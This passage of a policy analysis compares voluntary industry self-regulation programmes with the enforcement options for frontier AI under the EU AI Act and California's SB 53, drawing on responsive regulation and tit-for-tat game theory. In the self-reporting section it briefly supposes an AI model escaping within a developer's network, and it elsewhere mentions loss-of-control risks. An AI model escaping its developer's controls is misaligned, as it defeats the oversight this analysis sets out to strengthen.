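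If the law fined only false statements, a company could miss every target and stay within the law by admitting it. The remedy would then depend on customers, staff or legislators reacting to the admission. Such a rule would also remove SB 53's main addition, the duty to comply. A mixed rule would avoid much of this by fining any failure to meet a short list of minimum duties and, beyond that list, fining only false statements. A company would then risk no extra fines by promising more than the minimum, as long as it reported honestly on what it did.

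A company has less reason to make a loose promise if an outside reviewer can publicly call it too weak. Anthropic's policy describes how this might work. A reviewer with no financial interest in the company would see an almost unredacted risk report and publish an assessment of its reasoning, usually within 30 days. But the policy requires this only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. The yearly third-party review that Anthropic also promises covers procedure, not whether the safeguards are good enough.

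Karnofsky defends the late trigger on practical grounds. He argues that Anthropic would find it hard to answer an unfair review without revealing confidential details, and that few qualified organisations are fully independent, because Anthropic's employees have many friends in AI safety and may donate to the nonprofits that would do the reviewing. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create suitable organisations by committing to work with them. That would not settle what a reviewer should count as adequate, and Anthropic warns that organisations may differ greatly in what they consider good risk assessment.

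## How comparable voluntary programmes fared

American chemical companies began regulating themselves under a common programme in 1989, and from 2005 their trade association required them to hire outside auditors. Economists have measured how both steps affected pollution and accidents, but nobody can yet do the same for AI safety frameworks. Nuclear operators, European carmakers, online platforms and factories subject to US air pollution law have also made voluntary commitments, with varying degrees of legal force.

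### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. By 1990, 58 percent of Americans had an unfavourable view of chemical companies. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with the Responsible Care programme, which every company had to adopt to remain a member. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices on subjects such as pollution, plant safety and emergency response.

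Like today's AI safety frameworks, the codes left the targets to the companies. The pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving a figure. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

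King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using reports to the Toxics Release Inventory from 3,606 plants at about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level. Companies that joined were dirtier than similar companies that did not, and their scores then improved more slowly.

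King and Lenox found that members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for lasting differences between companies. The estimate with those controls depends only on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. The study gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care made members improve faster, but much weaker reason to think it slowed them down.

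A member could still truthfully report impressive progress, because the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. The association's current figures also lack a comparison with non-members. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), members have reduced hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017, but without that comparison nobody can tell how much of the reduction is due to the programme.

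Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of the programme from the kind of company that joins it. They predicted membership from factors that should affect a company's decision to join but not the pollution of the plant under study. For example, pressure from regulators in New Jersey might persuade Dow Chemical to join, but it would not directly make a Dow plant in Louisiana cleaner. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of reductions.

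This method works only if plants do not learn much from one another. If Dow developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and then used it in Louisiana, the estimate would be wrong. The size of the effect also varies between versions of the research. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found no average change in pollution per employee, with increases of 7 to 9 percent in air pollution under some methods. Neither version found that the programme made members cleaner.

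The same two economists, however, estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) that membership cut accidents by about 69 percent. Slides by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, define reportable accidents as those that kill at least one person or put three in hospital. Such an accident makes the news and can harm every company in the industry, while routine emissions attract less attention. This fits King and Lenox's view that the companies joined forces mainly to protect their shared reputation. If AI developers behave the same way, they will press each other hardest about failures that the public can see.

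The association promised outside checks after the criticism. In 2002 its representative, Terry Yosie, responded to the research by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Certification by independent auditors became compulsory in 2005. Members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years.

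*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants. It used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities, and the effect was again statistically insignificant. Certification may still have had a small benefit, since normal variation between plants could hide it. Changes in the number of serious accidents are also hard to detect because such accidents are rare.

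Weak certification requirements are a likely reason for the disappointing result. According to a 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, a company had to show that it had a system for setting goals and checking progress, but no rule specified how low its emissions should be. They also report that government regulation covered 75 percent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988. The auditors may therefore have been checking many things that companies already had to do. A compliance review of a weak AI framework would have the same limitation.

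### Nuclear operators and their own inspectors

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They feared that another serious accident anywhere could close all their plants. Every operator joined and agreed to let teams of INPO staff and engineers from other plants inspect its reactors about every two years, usually for about two weeks.

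INPO does not publish its ratings, but the companies' chief executives see them at a private meeting. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how embarrassing it was to have a poor rating shown to the heads of all the other companies. The industry's own insurer requires companies to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when setting premiums.

Philadelphia Electric, the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, resisted this pressure for years, and INPO's criticism of the plant's management had little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told Philadelphia Electric that its recovery plan would not fix the management problems, and took this criticism to the company's directors. The two most senior executives left in 1988, and the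 plant restarted the following year.

At Peach Bottom, confidential criticism did not work until it came with a shutdown and reached people who could replace the managers. INPO's inspectors had found the problem long before then, much as bank examiners did at Silicon Valley Bank. Although INPO usually keeps its findings confidential, King and Lenox report that it had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

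Rees concluded that INPO had greatly improved safety. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to between one and two in the early 1990s, which is consistent with his conclusion. But his book is a detailed case study with no comparison group. Every operator joined at about the same time, and the commission tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much of the improvement would have happened without INPO.

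Peer review also misses problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The corrosion had been going on for years, and neither INPO's reviewers nor the commission's inspectors had caught it.

Rees named several conditions that helped INPO and that the chemical industry lacked. There were few companies, regulation limited competition between them, and the commission served as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Across a wider range of programmes, King similarly found that the effective ones use pressure from outside the industry and impartial checks on compliance, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. Responsible Care added such checks in 2005 but never had a regulator behind it as INPO did.

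### European carmakers and carbon dioxide

In July 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, a quarter less than the 1995 average of about 186 grams. Japanese and Korean manufacturers promised the same for 2009. Nobody could fine a carmaker for missing the target, but the Commission monitored progress and warned that it would propose a law if the industry fell short.

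New cars in the EU averaged about 154 grams in 2008, so the industry had achieved roughly 70 percent of the promised reduction. Carmakers blamed the shortfall on customers who wanted larger cars and on safety rules that made cars heavier. The promise probably contributed too, because it applied to the association as a whole and did not say how much each company had to do. A carmaker that invested heavily in efficient engines would have shared the credit with competitors that did not.

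The binding law of 2009 gave each company a target based on the weight of its cars and set an industry average of 130 grams by 2015. A company that missed its target paid €5 per car for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that, so missing by 10 grams cost €710 per car. The industry reached an average of 127 grams in 2013, two years early. Official emissions fell by nearly 4 percent a year between 2008 and 2013, compared with about 1.4 percent a year under the promise.

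Fuel prices, taxes and the recession also influenced which cars people bought, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the law. A more serious problem is that the figures come from laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that new cars on the road emitted about 9 percent more than their official figures in 2001 and about 42 percent more in 2015.

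Official emissions fell 29 percent over those years, from about 170 to 120 grams. If those estimates of the gap are right, emissions on the road fell only 8 percent, from about 185 to 170 grams. The gap had begun to grow under the voluntary agreement, but it grew much faster once a company's fines depended on the test. The law changed what carmakers did, but much of the change was in how cars performed in the laboratory.

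### Online platforms and disinformation

Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018. They promised to cut off advertising money to those who spread disinformation, make political advertising more transparent, close fake accounts and help researchers. The platforms reported on their own progress, and the European Commission could do little about a poor report except criticise it. In 2020 the Commission found that the platforms applied the code unevenly, gave researchers too little data and produced reports that were hard to compare.

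A stronger version of the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation followed in 2022, with 44 commitments and 128 measures. That year the EU also adopted the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to society and allows fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought and would later rename X, left the code in May 2023, three months before those duties began to apply to it.

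In February 2025 the European Commission endorsed the Code of Practice on Disinformation as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, with effect from 1 July that year. Signing remains voluntary, but signatories must have an outside auditor check every year whether they kept their commitments. The Commission uses the code as a benchmark for whether a large platform is reducing the risk of disinformation. The Code of Practice for AI models has a similar status, but no comparable audit.

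X was still bound by the law after it left the code. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million under the Act, in part because its advertising archive was inadequate and it gave researchers too little access to data. The code had covered both subjects. But the fine came two and a half years after X withdrew and did not concern disinformation itself.

The platforms that stayed in the code used the transition to cut their commitments. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checking to search results or YouTube and would drop the code's fact-checking commitments before the conversion. The Berlin group Democracy Reporting International calculated that the large platforms had reduced their commitments by almost a third since 2022. This is stronger evidence than any from AI that companies promise less as their promises gain legal force, but it is not conclusive,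 because several platforms were also turning against fact-checking in the United States, where the Act does not apply.

It is unclear whether the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation reduced disinformation. In 2023 the company TrustLab tested six platforms in three EU countries and found that disinformation was easiest to find on X, which had just left the code. A 2025 study led by the fact-checking group Science Feedback found the highest share of disinformation on TikTok, a signatory. Both studies compare platforms that differ in many other ways, and neither measured disinformation before the code began in 2018.

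### Factories that promised to police themselves

The carmakers missed their target even though the Commission had threatened to legislate, while the nuclear operators, whose institute had a regulator's backing, improved. A background threat is therefore not enough to make companies keep a promise. Short and Toffel (2010) examined what else matters in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, so they could compare many similar promises made under one federal policy.

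The US Environmental Protection Agency introduced its Audit Policy in 1995. If a facility discovers its own violation, reports it promptly, corrects it and undertakes to prevent it from happening again, the agency reduces the punitive part of the fine. It waives that part entirely if the facility found the violation through a systematic audit or a similar procedure, and normally cuts it by 75 percent otherwise. The agency can still recover any money the facility saved by breaking the rules.

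Once a facility has the discount, it can ignore its promise to police itself without consequence until an inspector comes. Some facilities set up proper internal audits, while others may do little more than send the letter. Short and Toffel found that whether a facility went on to comply better depended on how closely regulators watched it, whether it had made its promise under an explicit threat, and its earlier record.

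Facilities were more likely to keep their promise when regulators watched them closely, and also when regulators watched their competitors closely. A manager asking for money for pollution controls can point to the next inspection and assure colleagues that rival companies face the same costs. Without inspections, the manager might reasonably suspect that rivals are avoiding them.

Facilities that made their promises under an explicit threat of sanctions were less likely to follow through than those that promised without one. Such threats were quite common. The agency sometimes wrote to companies in a particular industry, inviting them to audit themselves and report violations, and warning that those that did not could face inspections and full penalties.

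These two results seem to conflict, because inspections are frightening only if penalties may follow. Short and Toffel explain them by normative motivation, a company's wish to comply because it regards the law as legitimate or compliance as right. Regular inspections support this motivation by reminding people that the law matters and applies to everyone. A threat tied to the promise gives the company a different reason to make it, which is to avoid a penalty. Once the company has promised, it may see no need for further effort. Parents at the Israeli day-care centres may similarly have seen no need to arrive on time once they were paying the late fee.

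A simpler explanation is that a facility which comes forward only when the agency threatens it was probably less willing to comply in the first place. Threats would then lower the average commitment among facilities that made promises by adding reluctant ones to the group, without weakening any facility's own commitment.

If threats destroy companies' good intentions, a regulator should avoid them when asking for a promise. If threats only bring in reluctant companies, they may still be worthwhile, because even a half-kept promise from such a company could be better than none. It is hard to rule out either possibility from records of what facilities did, because these do not show what managers were thinking.

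The finding on surveillance is easier to trust. Inspectors concentrate on facilities they suspect, and more visits uncover more violations, so closely watched facilities should appear to comply less well. If they still appear to comply better after making a promise, the true benefit of surveillance may be larger than the estimate. The estimate could instead be too high if inspectors mostly visited large plants that also had better compliance staff.

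Facilities with poor records were significantly less likely to keep their promises. This limits the usefulness of the approach, because those are the facilities regulators most want to improve. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

*Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced enforcement. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that facilities that voluntarily disclosed a violation and promised to police themselves improved afterwards, and that regulators then scrutinised them less. This saved the agency effort, and its trust was justified on average. But a regulator that withdraws surveillance can undermine its own success, because surveillance makes such promises more reliable.

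The AI Office made a similar choice when it sent no formal security questions to some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them. Short and Toffel's evidence suggests that the Office would do better to keep questioning the developers it trusts, and to let each see that it questions their competitors too.

### Comparing the programmes

| Programme | Promise | Force behind it | Evidence | Result | Main weakness of the evidence |
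|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before certification | Follow six codes, with targets set by each company | Expulsion, never used | Members compared with other chemical plants | No cleaner; probably fewer serious accidents | Companies chose whether to join |
| Responsible Care, from 2005 | The same goals under a new management system | Compulsory outside audits | Change at members' plants compared with change elsewhere | No discernible effect on emissions or accidents | Small effects are hard to detect |
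| INPO | Accept peer inspections and correct problems | Private ratings, insurance, a regulator that can close plants | Case study and industry figures | Far fewer emergency shutdowns | No comparison group; regulation tightened too |
| Carmakers' agreement | Average of 140 g/km by 2008 | Threat of a law | Official test figures | Missed, at about 154 g/km | Test figures drifted away from the road |
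| Disinformation code | Measures on advertising, fake accounts and research access | None at first; a benchmark under the Digital Services Act from 2025 | Company reports and a few outside measurements | Unclear; X left and others cut commitments | No measurement from before the code |
| Self-policing under the Clean Air Act | Find, report and prevent violations | Inspections and ordinary penalties | Facilities compared by surveillance, threats and record | Better compliance under close surveillance and without explicit threats | Motives and willingness are hard to observe |

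The programmes with a strong regulator nearby did best, but the table cannot prove that the regulator was the reason. The industries differ in too many respects, and the same difficulty arises within each programme when researchers compare companies that joined with companies that did not. Statisticians call this the selection problem:

*observed difference = effect of the programme + difference that would have existed anyway*

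Suppose an industry has ten careful companies, which cut their accidents by 6 percent a year, and ten struggling ones, which cut theirs by 2 percent. A new programme has no effect on any of them. If eight careful and two struggling companies join, members cut accidents by an average of 5.2 percent a year and non-members by 2.8 percent, so the programme looks effective. If two careful and eight struggling companies join instead, the figures are reversed and the programme looks harmful.

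The bias can run in either direction. Dirtier companies joined Responsible Care, perhaps because they had more to gain from its good name. The effect of the 33/50 programme, in which American companies pledged in the 1990s to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, is similarly uncertain. Innes and Sam (2008) note that one study credited the programme with significant reductions, while a later one argued that the effect disappears after allowing for changes over time.

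Researchers can reduce the problem by studying cases where a programme changes its rules for existing members, as Responsible Care did in 2005, or where something unrelated to performance pushes some companies to join. Neither method works if every company joins at once, as happened in nuclear power.

Frontier AI has both difficulties. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored highest on the White House commitments, but they may have joined the forum because they already took safety more seriously or because they had larger safety teams. Nearly all the leading developers now have a framework, so few companies without one remain for comparison. With only about a dozen frontier developers, one careless company moving from one group to the other could reverse the result.

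## When to move from dialogue to penalties

The factories that Short and Toffel studied kept their promises better when inspectors watched them closely, but worse when an explicit threat had prompted the promise. A regulator therefore needs to be able to punish companies without opening every conversation with a threat. Under responsive regulation, the best-known theory of how to do this, regulators should try persuasion first, switch to penalties if a company exploits it, and return to persuasion once the company cooperates (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992).

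### Why persuasion comes first

Some of the reasons to try persuasion first are practical. Persuasion costs much less than going to court, so a regulator that succeeds with it can supervise more companies. Heavy punishment encourages companies to look for loopholes, which the state then closes with ever more detailed rules. Where technology changes quickly, as it does in frontier AI, such rules go out of date before anyone can enforce them.

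Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that companies care about more than money. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and watched inspectors at work in several industries, including nursing homes and coal mining. Some nursing homes made expensive changes even where the regulator never took anyone to court, because the managers thought the changes were right or because the law required them. Treating such managers as cheats insults them and gives them a reason to resist. But managers who care mainly about profit will take advantage of a regulator that only persuades.

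A friendly inspector also learns more. Braithwaite often saw a mine's safety director take the inspector aside, point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and ask the inspector to insist on the repair. A safety researcher at an AI developer might do the same with the AI Office, but probably not if every meeting felt like the start of a prosecution.

This fieldwork cannot establish how common each kind of manager is. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, who ran wartime price controls in the United States. He thought that 20 percent of companies would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and 75 percent would obey if they expected the 5 percent to be punished. *Building Better Compliance*, an article in the Texas Law Review, points out that Bowles based these figures on experience rather than systematic research.

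### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite draw a regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base because the regulator uses it most. In their example, the steps above it are a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence. The regulator moves up the pyramid if a company keeps resisting and back down if it starts to cooperate. *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (Braithwaite, 2007) adds that the regulator should explain its disapproval fully and listen to the company's objections throughout.

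The powers of the EU and California fit on such a pyramid roughly as follows, from the mildest to the harshest:

| Step | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | Compliance talks, structured dialogue | Informal contact |
| Demand answers | Request for information | Subpoena |
| Test the model | Evaluation by the AI Office or its experts | No power in SB 53 |
| Require changes | Binding commitments, request for measures | Court order under consumer or nuisance law |
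| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 |
| Remove the model | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | No power in SB 53's penalty clause |

In the EU, the institution whose officials start the dialogue can also impose penalties. California's Attorney General has to convince a judge before imposing anything harsher than a subpoena.

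A regulator is weaker without a full range of sanctions, from mild to severe. If its only real power is to take a television station off the air, it cannot use that power against ordinary breaches, and the station knows this. If even its harshest sanction is mild, a bold company can find breaches that are profitable despite any penalty. SB 53 leaves California in this second position when a single release is worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI can be seen as an attempt to use older law for the sanctions that SB 53 lacks.

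Ayres and Braithwaite expect a regulator with a very severe sanction in reserve to need it less often. They call such agencies "benign big guns". In a study of 96 Australian regulators, one group had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or stopping production on oil rigs, but hardly ever used them. The study could not measure whether these agencies achieved their goals. An agency that has become too close to its industry would also rarely use its powers, so the pattern only weakly supports the theory. Braithwaite stresses in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that a severe sanction works only alongside a range of milder ones.

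The same reasoning applies to a whole industry. If self-regulation fails, the state can move to what Ayres and Braithwaite call enforced self-regulation, in which each company must write its own rules, a public authority ratifies them, and the state enforces them if the company does not. SB 53 comes close to this but has no ratification step.

### The game behind the theory

Ayres and Braithwaite draw on a mathematical model of enforcement from Scholz (1984), *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, in which a company and a regulator meet repeatedly. In each round, the company complies or evades and the regulator is flexible or strict, without either knowing in advance what the other will do. Scholz illustrates the model with air pollution in California. He based two of the four outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual conflict, on real cases with rough figures,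 and invented the other two.

| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | Pollution falls by 100 tons; company pays $2 million | Falls by 125 tons; company pays $4 million |
| Company evades | Falls by 50 tons; company pays $1 million | Falls by 75 tons; company pays $3 million |

The company saves $1 million by evading and the regulator cuts another 25 tons by being strict, whatever the other does. If both think only about the current round, the company evades, the regulator is strict, and both do worse than if they had cooperated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

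When a regulator deals with the same company repeatedly, it can play "tit for tat", which means being flexible at first and then treating the company in each round as it behaved in the last. A company that evades now loses flexible treatment later. This deters evasion only if the company cares enough about later rounds.

Some simpler numbers, which are not Scholz's own, show how this works. Suppose a round is worth 3 to the company if both sides cooperate, 5 if it evades a flexible regulator, and 1 if both are hostile. Let *w* be the weight the company gives to the next round compared with this one, so that 0 means it ignores the future. If the regulator stays hostile for good after one evasion, the company compares two totals:

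- always complying: 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 / (1 − *w*)
- evading: 5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*)

Complying is at least as good when

*w ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5*

If a single evasion is worth 11 instead of 5, the condition becomes

*w ≥ (11 − 3) / (11 − 1) = 0.8*

### When one release is worth a great deal

The larger payoff better describes a developer that could skip a safeguard and release a model before its competitors. Scholz's weight depends on how heavily the company discounts future money and how likely it thinks another round is. He used a cost of capital of 20 percent, a 1970s estimate for an average industrial company, which gives a weight of about 0.8 for a round one year away. That is well above the 0.5 threshold but leaves no margin over the 0.8 threshold that applies with the larger payoff. If the company also sees a 10 percent chance that there will be no next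 round, perhaps because Congress might override the law, the weight falls to 0.72 and evasion becomes the better choice for the company.

Slow detection has a similar effect, because a longer round in Scholz's model can represent the time the regulator needs to find out what the company did. If detection takes two years instead of one, the weight falls from 0.8 to 0.64.

A valuable release also makes forgiveness risky. Under strict tit for tat, the company can evade, comply for one round while the regulator is strict, and then evade again. If complying under a strict regulator is worth nothing to the company and evasion is worth 5, the company still prefers to comply throughout as long as it values the next round at least two-thirds as much as the current one. If evasion is worth 11, the company prefers to evade even if it values both rounds equally, because two rounds of steady compliance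 are worth at most 6.

The regulator then has to stay strict for much longer or take back part of the gain. If it recovered 6 of the 11, evasion would again be worth only 5. California's demand that OpenAI give up profits from its alleged misconduct works this way, while a small capped fine does not.

Frontier AI suits the model well in one respect, because there are few developers to supervise. Scholz thought cooperation was harder for agencies that rarely see the companies they regulate. The US workplace safety agency had 1,515 sites per inspector, compared with 63 at California's milk and dairy agency. The AI Office has 34 people in its compliance team and 38 in its safety team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). These teams also supervise other providers, but they could check each of the dozen or so frontier developers often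 enough to keep the rounds short.

### What happened when researchers tested it

The best-known test is *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (Nielsen and Parker, 2009). It measured how companies perceived the reactions of the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, the country's competition regulator, during investigations and enforcement. It distinguished tit for tat from a "restorative justice" style, which relies on respectful discussion and repairing harm.

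The study found little tit for tat in practice. Where it occurred, there was slight evidence that it improved companies' behaviour, but none that it improved their attitudes. The restorative style had a clearer effect on attitudes but none on behaviour, which suggests that respectful treatment alone will not change what a company does. Because the regulator rarely played tit for tat, the study neither confirms nor refutes the theory's main prediction.

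The regulator was not simply too soft to escalate. Parker and Nielsen's *The Fels Effect* describes how its former chairman, Allan Fels, aggressively used the media to promote tough enforcement. An agency can also depart from tit for tat by forgiving too little. Companies' perceptions may differ from what the officials did, but a threat cannot influence a company that does not notice it.

Misunderstanding of this kind seems to be common. In *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, Mascini and Van Wijk (2009) studied food inspectors through observations, interviews and a survey. The inspectors treated similar cases differently and could not always use the enforcement style they thought best. Companies also tended to see them as more coercive than the inspectors intended. The AI Office already has this problem, since journalists have described its requests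 for information as an investigation.

*Civil Penalties and Responsive Regulation* (Welsh 2009) found that Australia's corporate regulator did not use civil penalties as the pyramid envisages, although the law allowed it to. Giving officials a complete set of powers evidently does not ensure that they use them in escalating order.

The evidence in favour of responsive regulation is less direct. On his website, Braithwaite lists as supporting evidence a 2016 review of research on corporate crime by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson, Melissa Rorie and others. The review found that combinations of enforcement measures worked more reliably than single ones. This supports having several tools, but it does not show that a regulator should start with the mildest.

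*Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) hypothesizes that results vary because escalation works only if the regulator can bring the law into line with what the people it regulates consider right. If so, the AI Office may have an easier task with safety staff, many of whom already want strong safeguards, than with executives who see EU law as an attack on American business.

### Where escalation breaks down

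Regulators often fail to escalate even when persuasion has stopped working, as the examiners at Silicon Valley Bank did. Companies can exploit this by delaying. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss research by Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin showing that a company can gain from delay even when complying would cost less than the penalty, because negotiation postpones the cost and may win concessions. They argue that regulators must therefore move a company up the pyramid for the delay itself. The AI Act does not require this, but the AI Office could set its own timetable and tell a company in advance what will happen if an answer is late or incomplete.

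The most severe sanction may also be too drastic to be a credible threat, since withdrawing a widely used model would hurt its customers as well. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend intermediate sanctions for this reason. Restricting one dangerous capability, or stopping new sales while existing customers keep their access, would be easier to defend than complete withdrawal.

A regulator can bluff until a company decides to fight. The sociologist Keith Hawkins studied British water pollution inspectors whose targets risked only tiny fines. The inspectors avoided mentioning the amounts and talked instead about the humiliation of appearing in court. The AI Office has much larger fines available, but it has never imposed one, and lawyers still dispute whether the Act covers models under test. Losing its first case would make every later threat less convincing, so the Office has good reason to choose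 that case carefully.

The most serious objection to tit for tat is that it lets a company exploit the regulator once before the regulator responds. That is tolerable when the harm is 50 tons of pollution, but not when a model might help someone cause mass casualties. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails against a profit-driven company that the regulator will meet only once. For companies that do not respond to incentives, they also want sanctions that physically prevent harm. One of their "benign big guns" is the drug regulator, which can keep a medicine off the market before anyone takes it.

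Escalating from dialogue to penalties can help enforce the duties that surround catastrophic risks, such as running promised evaluations and reporting incidents on time. A breach of these duties may not have hurt anyone yet, and the same duty will come up again, so a regulator that responds firmly can see whether the company improves before a catastrophe. For the few risks where one failure would be irreversible, the regulator should check the safeguards before release rather than wait to see whether the company cooperates.

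### Rewarding companies that report themselves

A company that discovers its own breach can report it or hope that nobody finds out. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added this choice to the economic model of fines. A company that cares only about money will report if

*reduced fine ≤ probability of detection × full fine*

In the earlier example, the authority had a 49 percent chance of discovering and proving a breach, and the maximum fine was €600 million. Hiding the breach costs the company €294 million on average, so it will report if the reduced fine for reporting is no higher than that. A reduced fine of exactly €294 million does not make breaches more attractive, because the company expects to pay the same amount either way. The authority saves the cost of finding the breach, and the company knows what it will pay.

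The discount has to be much larger when detection is unlikely, as it may be for an escape that never leaves a developer's own network. If the chance of detection is 5 percent, the company will pay at most €30 million to come forward, so the discount has to be at least 95 percent.

Even waiving the fine may not be enough if a report has other consequences. Suppose exposure would also cost the company €50 million in lawsuits and lost business. Hiding the breach would then carry a 5 percent chance of losing €650 million, including the fine, or €32.5 million on average, while reporting it would cost €50 million for certain. To make reporting the better choice, the authority would have to improve detection or limit how others can use the report, though limiting its use might deprive people harmed by the breach of evidence they need in court.

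Article 101 of the AI Act sets no fixed discount for companies that report their own violations. The Commission must keep a fine proportionate, so it could give credit for an early report, but a company cannot know in advance how much. A published rule would help. The Commission already has one for cartels, under which the first member to report the cartel can avoid the fine entirely.

The cases of OpenAI and Anthropic will show developers how much a company gains by being candid with regulators. Both companies came forward privately, and both may now face formal proceedings. In Scholz's terms, a regulator that punishes a cooperating company has defected too. If the Commission fines either company without visibly reducing the fine for its early report, other developers will have less reason to come forward. This risk does not justify dropping a case over poor safeguards, because reporting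 a failure does not fix it.

### The dispute over the pace of EU enforcement

Shortly before the AI Office gained its powers in August 2026, a Commission official told Soares that the Commission intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers while monitoring the market. Researchers and civil society groups, however, urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". In an open letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Henna Virkkunen, they argued that the credibility of the rules depended on penalties in appropriate cases.

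SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates safety frameworks, was among the organisations behind the letter. Its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to focus on the few providers with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident. She said it could start with cyber risks, but warned against neglecting biological risks or loss of control just because there had been no visible warning.

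The two sides are closer than they sound. The official did not rule out penalties, and evaluations and formal questions could partly meet Touzet's call to use the powers "actively and early". They differ mainly over which choice officials should have to justify, escalating or waiting.

The critics' best argument is that persuasion had already been tried in the year before August, when, by one official's account, the larger providers held back information. Tit for tat requires a prompt response to such withholding. An early penalty would also influence other developers, as fines on some American paper mills influenced other mills.

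The Office has a practical reason to be patient. Its enforcement team is small, and if it rushes into a weak case, it could lose and damage the Office's authority for years. Touzet put the number of people working on enforcement at only about 35. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

Political pressure is also a reason to delay, but a worse one. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". If the Commission visibly held back on AI because of such threats, developers would learn that they could avoid escalation by complaining to Washington.

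So far the Commission has moved up the pyramid in order, from talks to formal requests, then to more specific questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. In their November letter, which Uuk summarises, three civil society groups called on the Commission to continue with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Bloomberg's sources expect proceedings in December or January, which would still fall within Touzet's six months, ending in early February 2027.

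The Commission has not announced an evaluation of any model. An evaluation may be the most useful next step, because officials can start one without proving a breach. It would also address much of the critics' complaint without committing the Commission to a fine it might have to defend in court.

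## How well each mode suits frontier AI developers

To evaluate a model, the AI Office needs access to it and staff who can run the tests. In mid-2026 it had few such staff, and until August it could get access only if the developer offered it. Seven features of the frontier AI industry affect how much a regulator in this position can achieve through dialogue, disclosure or sanctions.

| Feature | Dialogue | Disclosure | Sanctions |
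|---|---|---|---|
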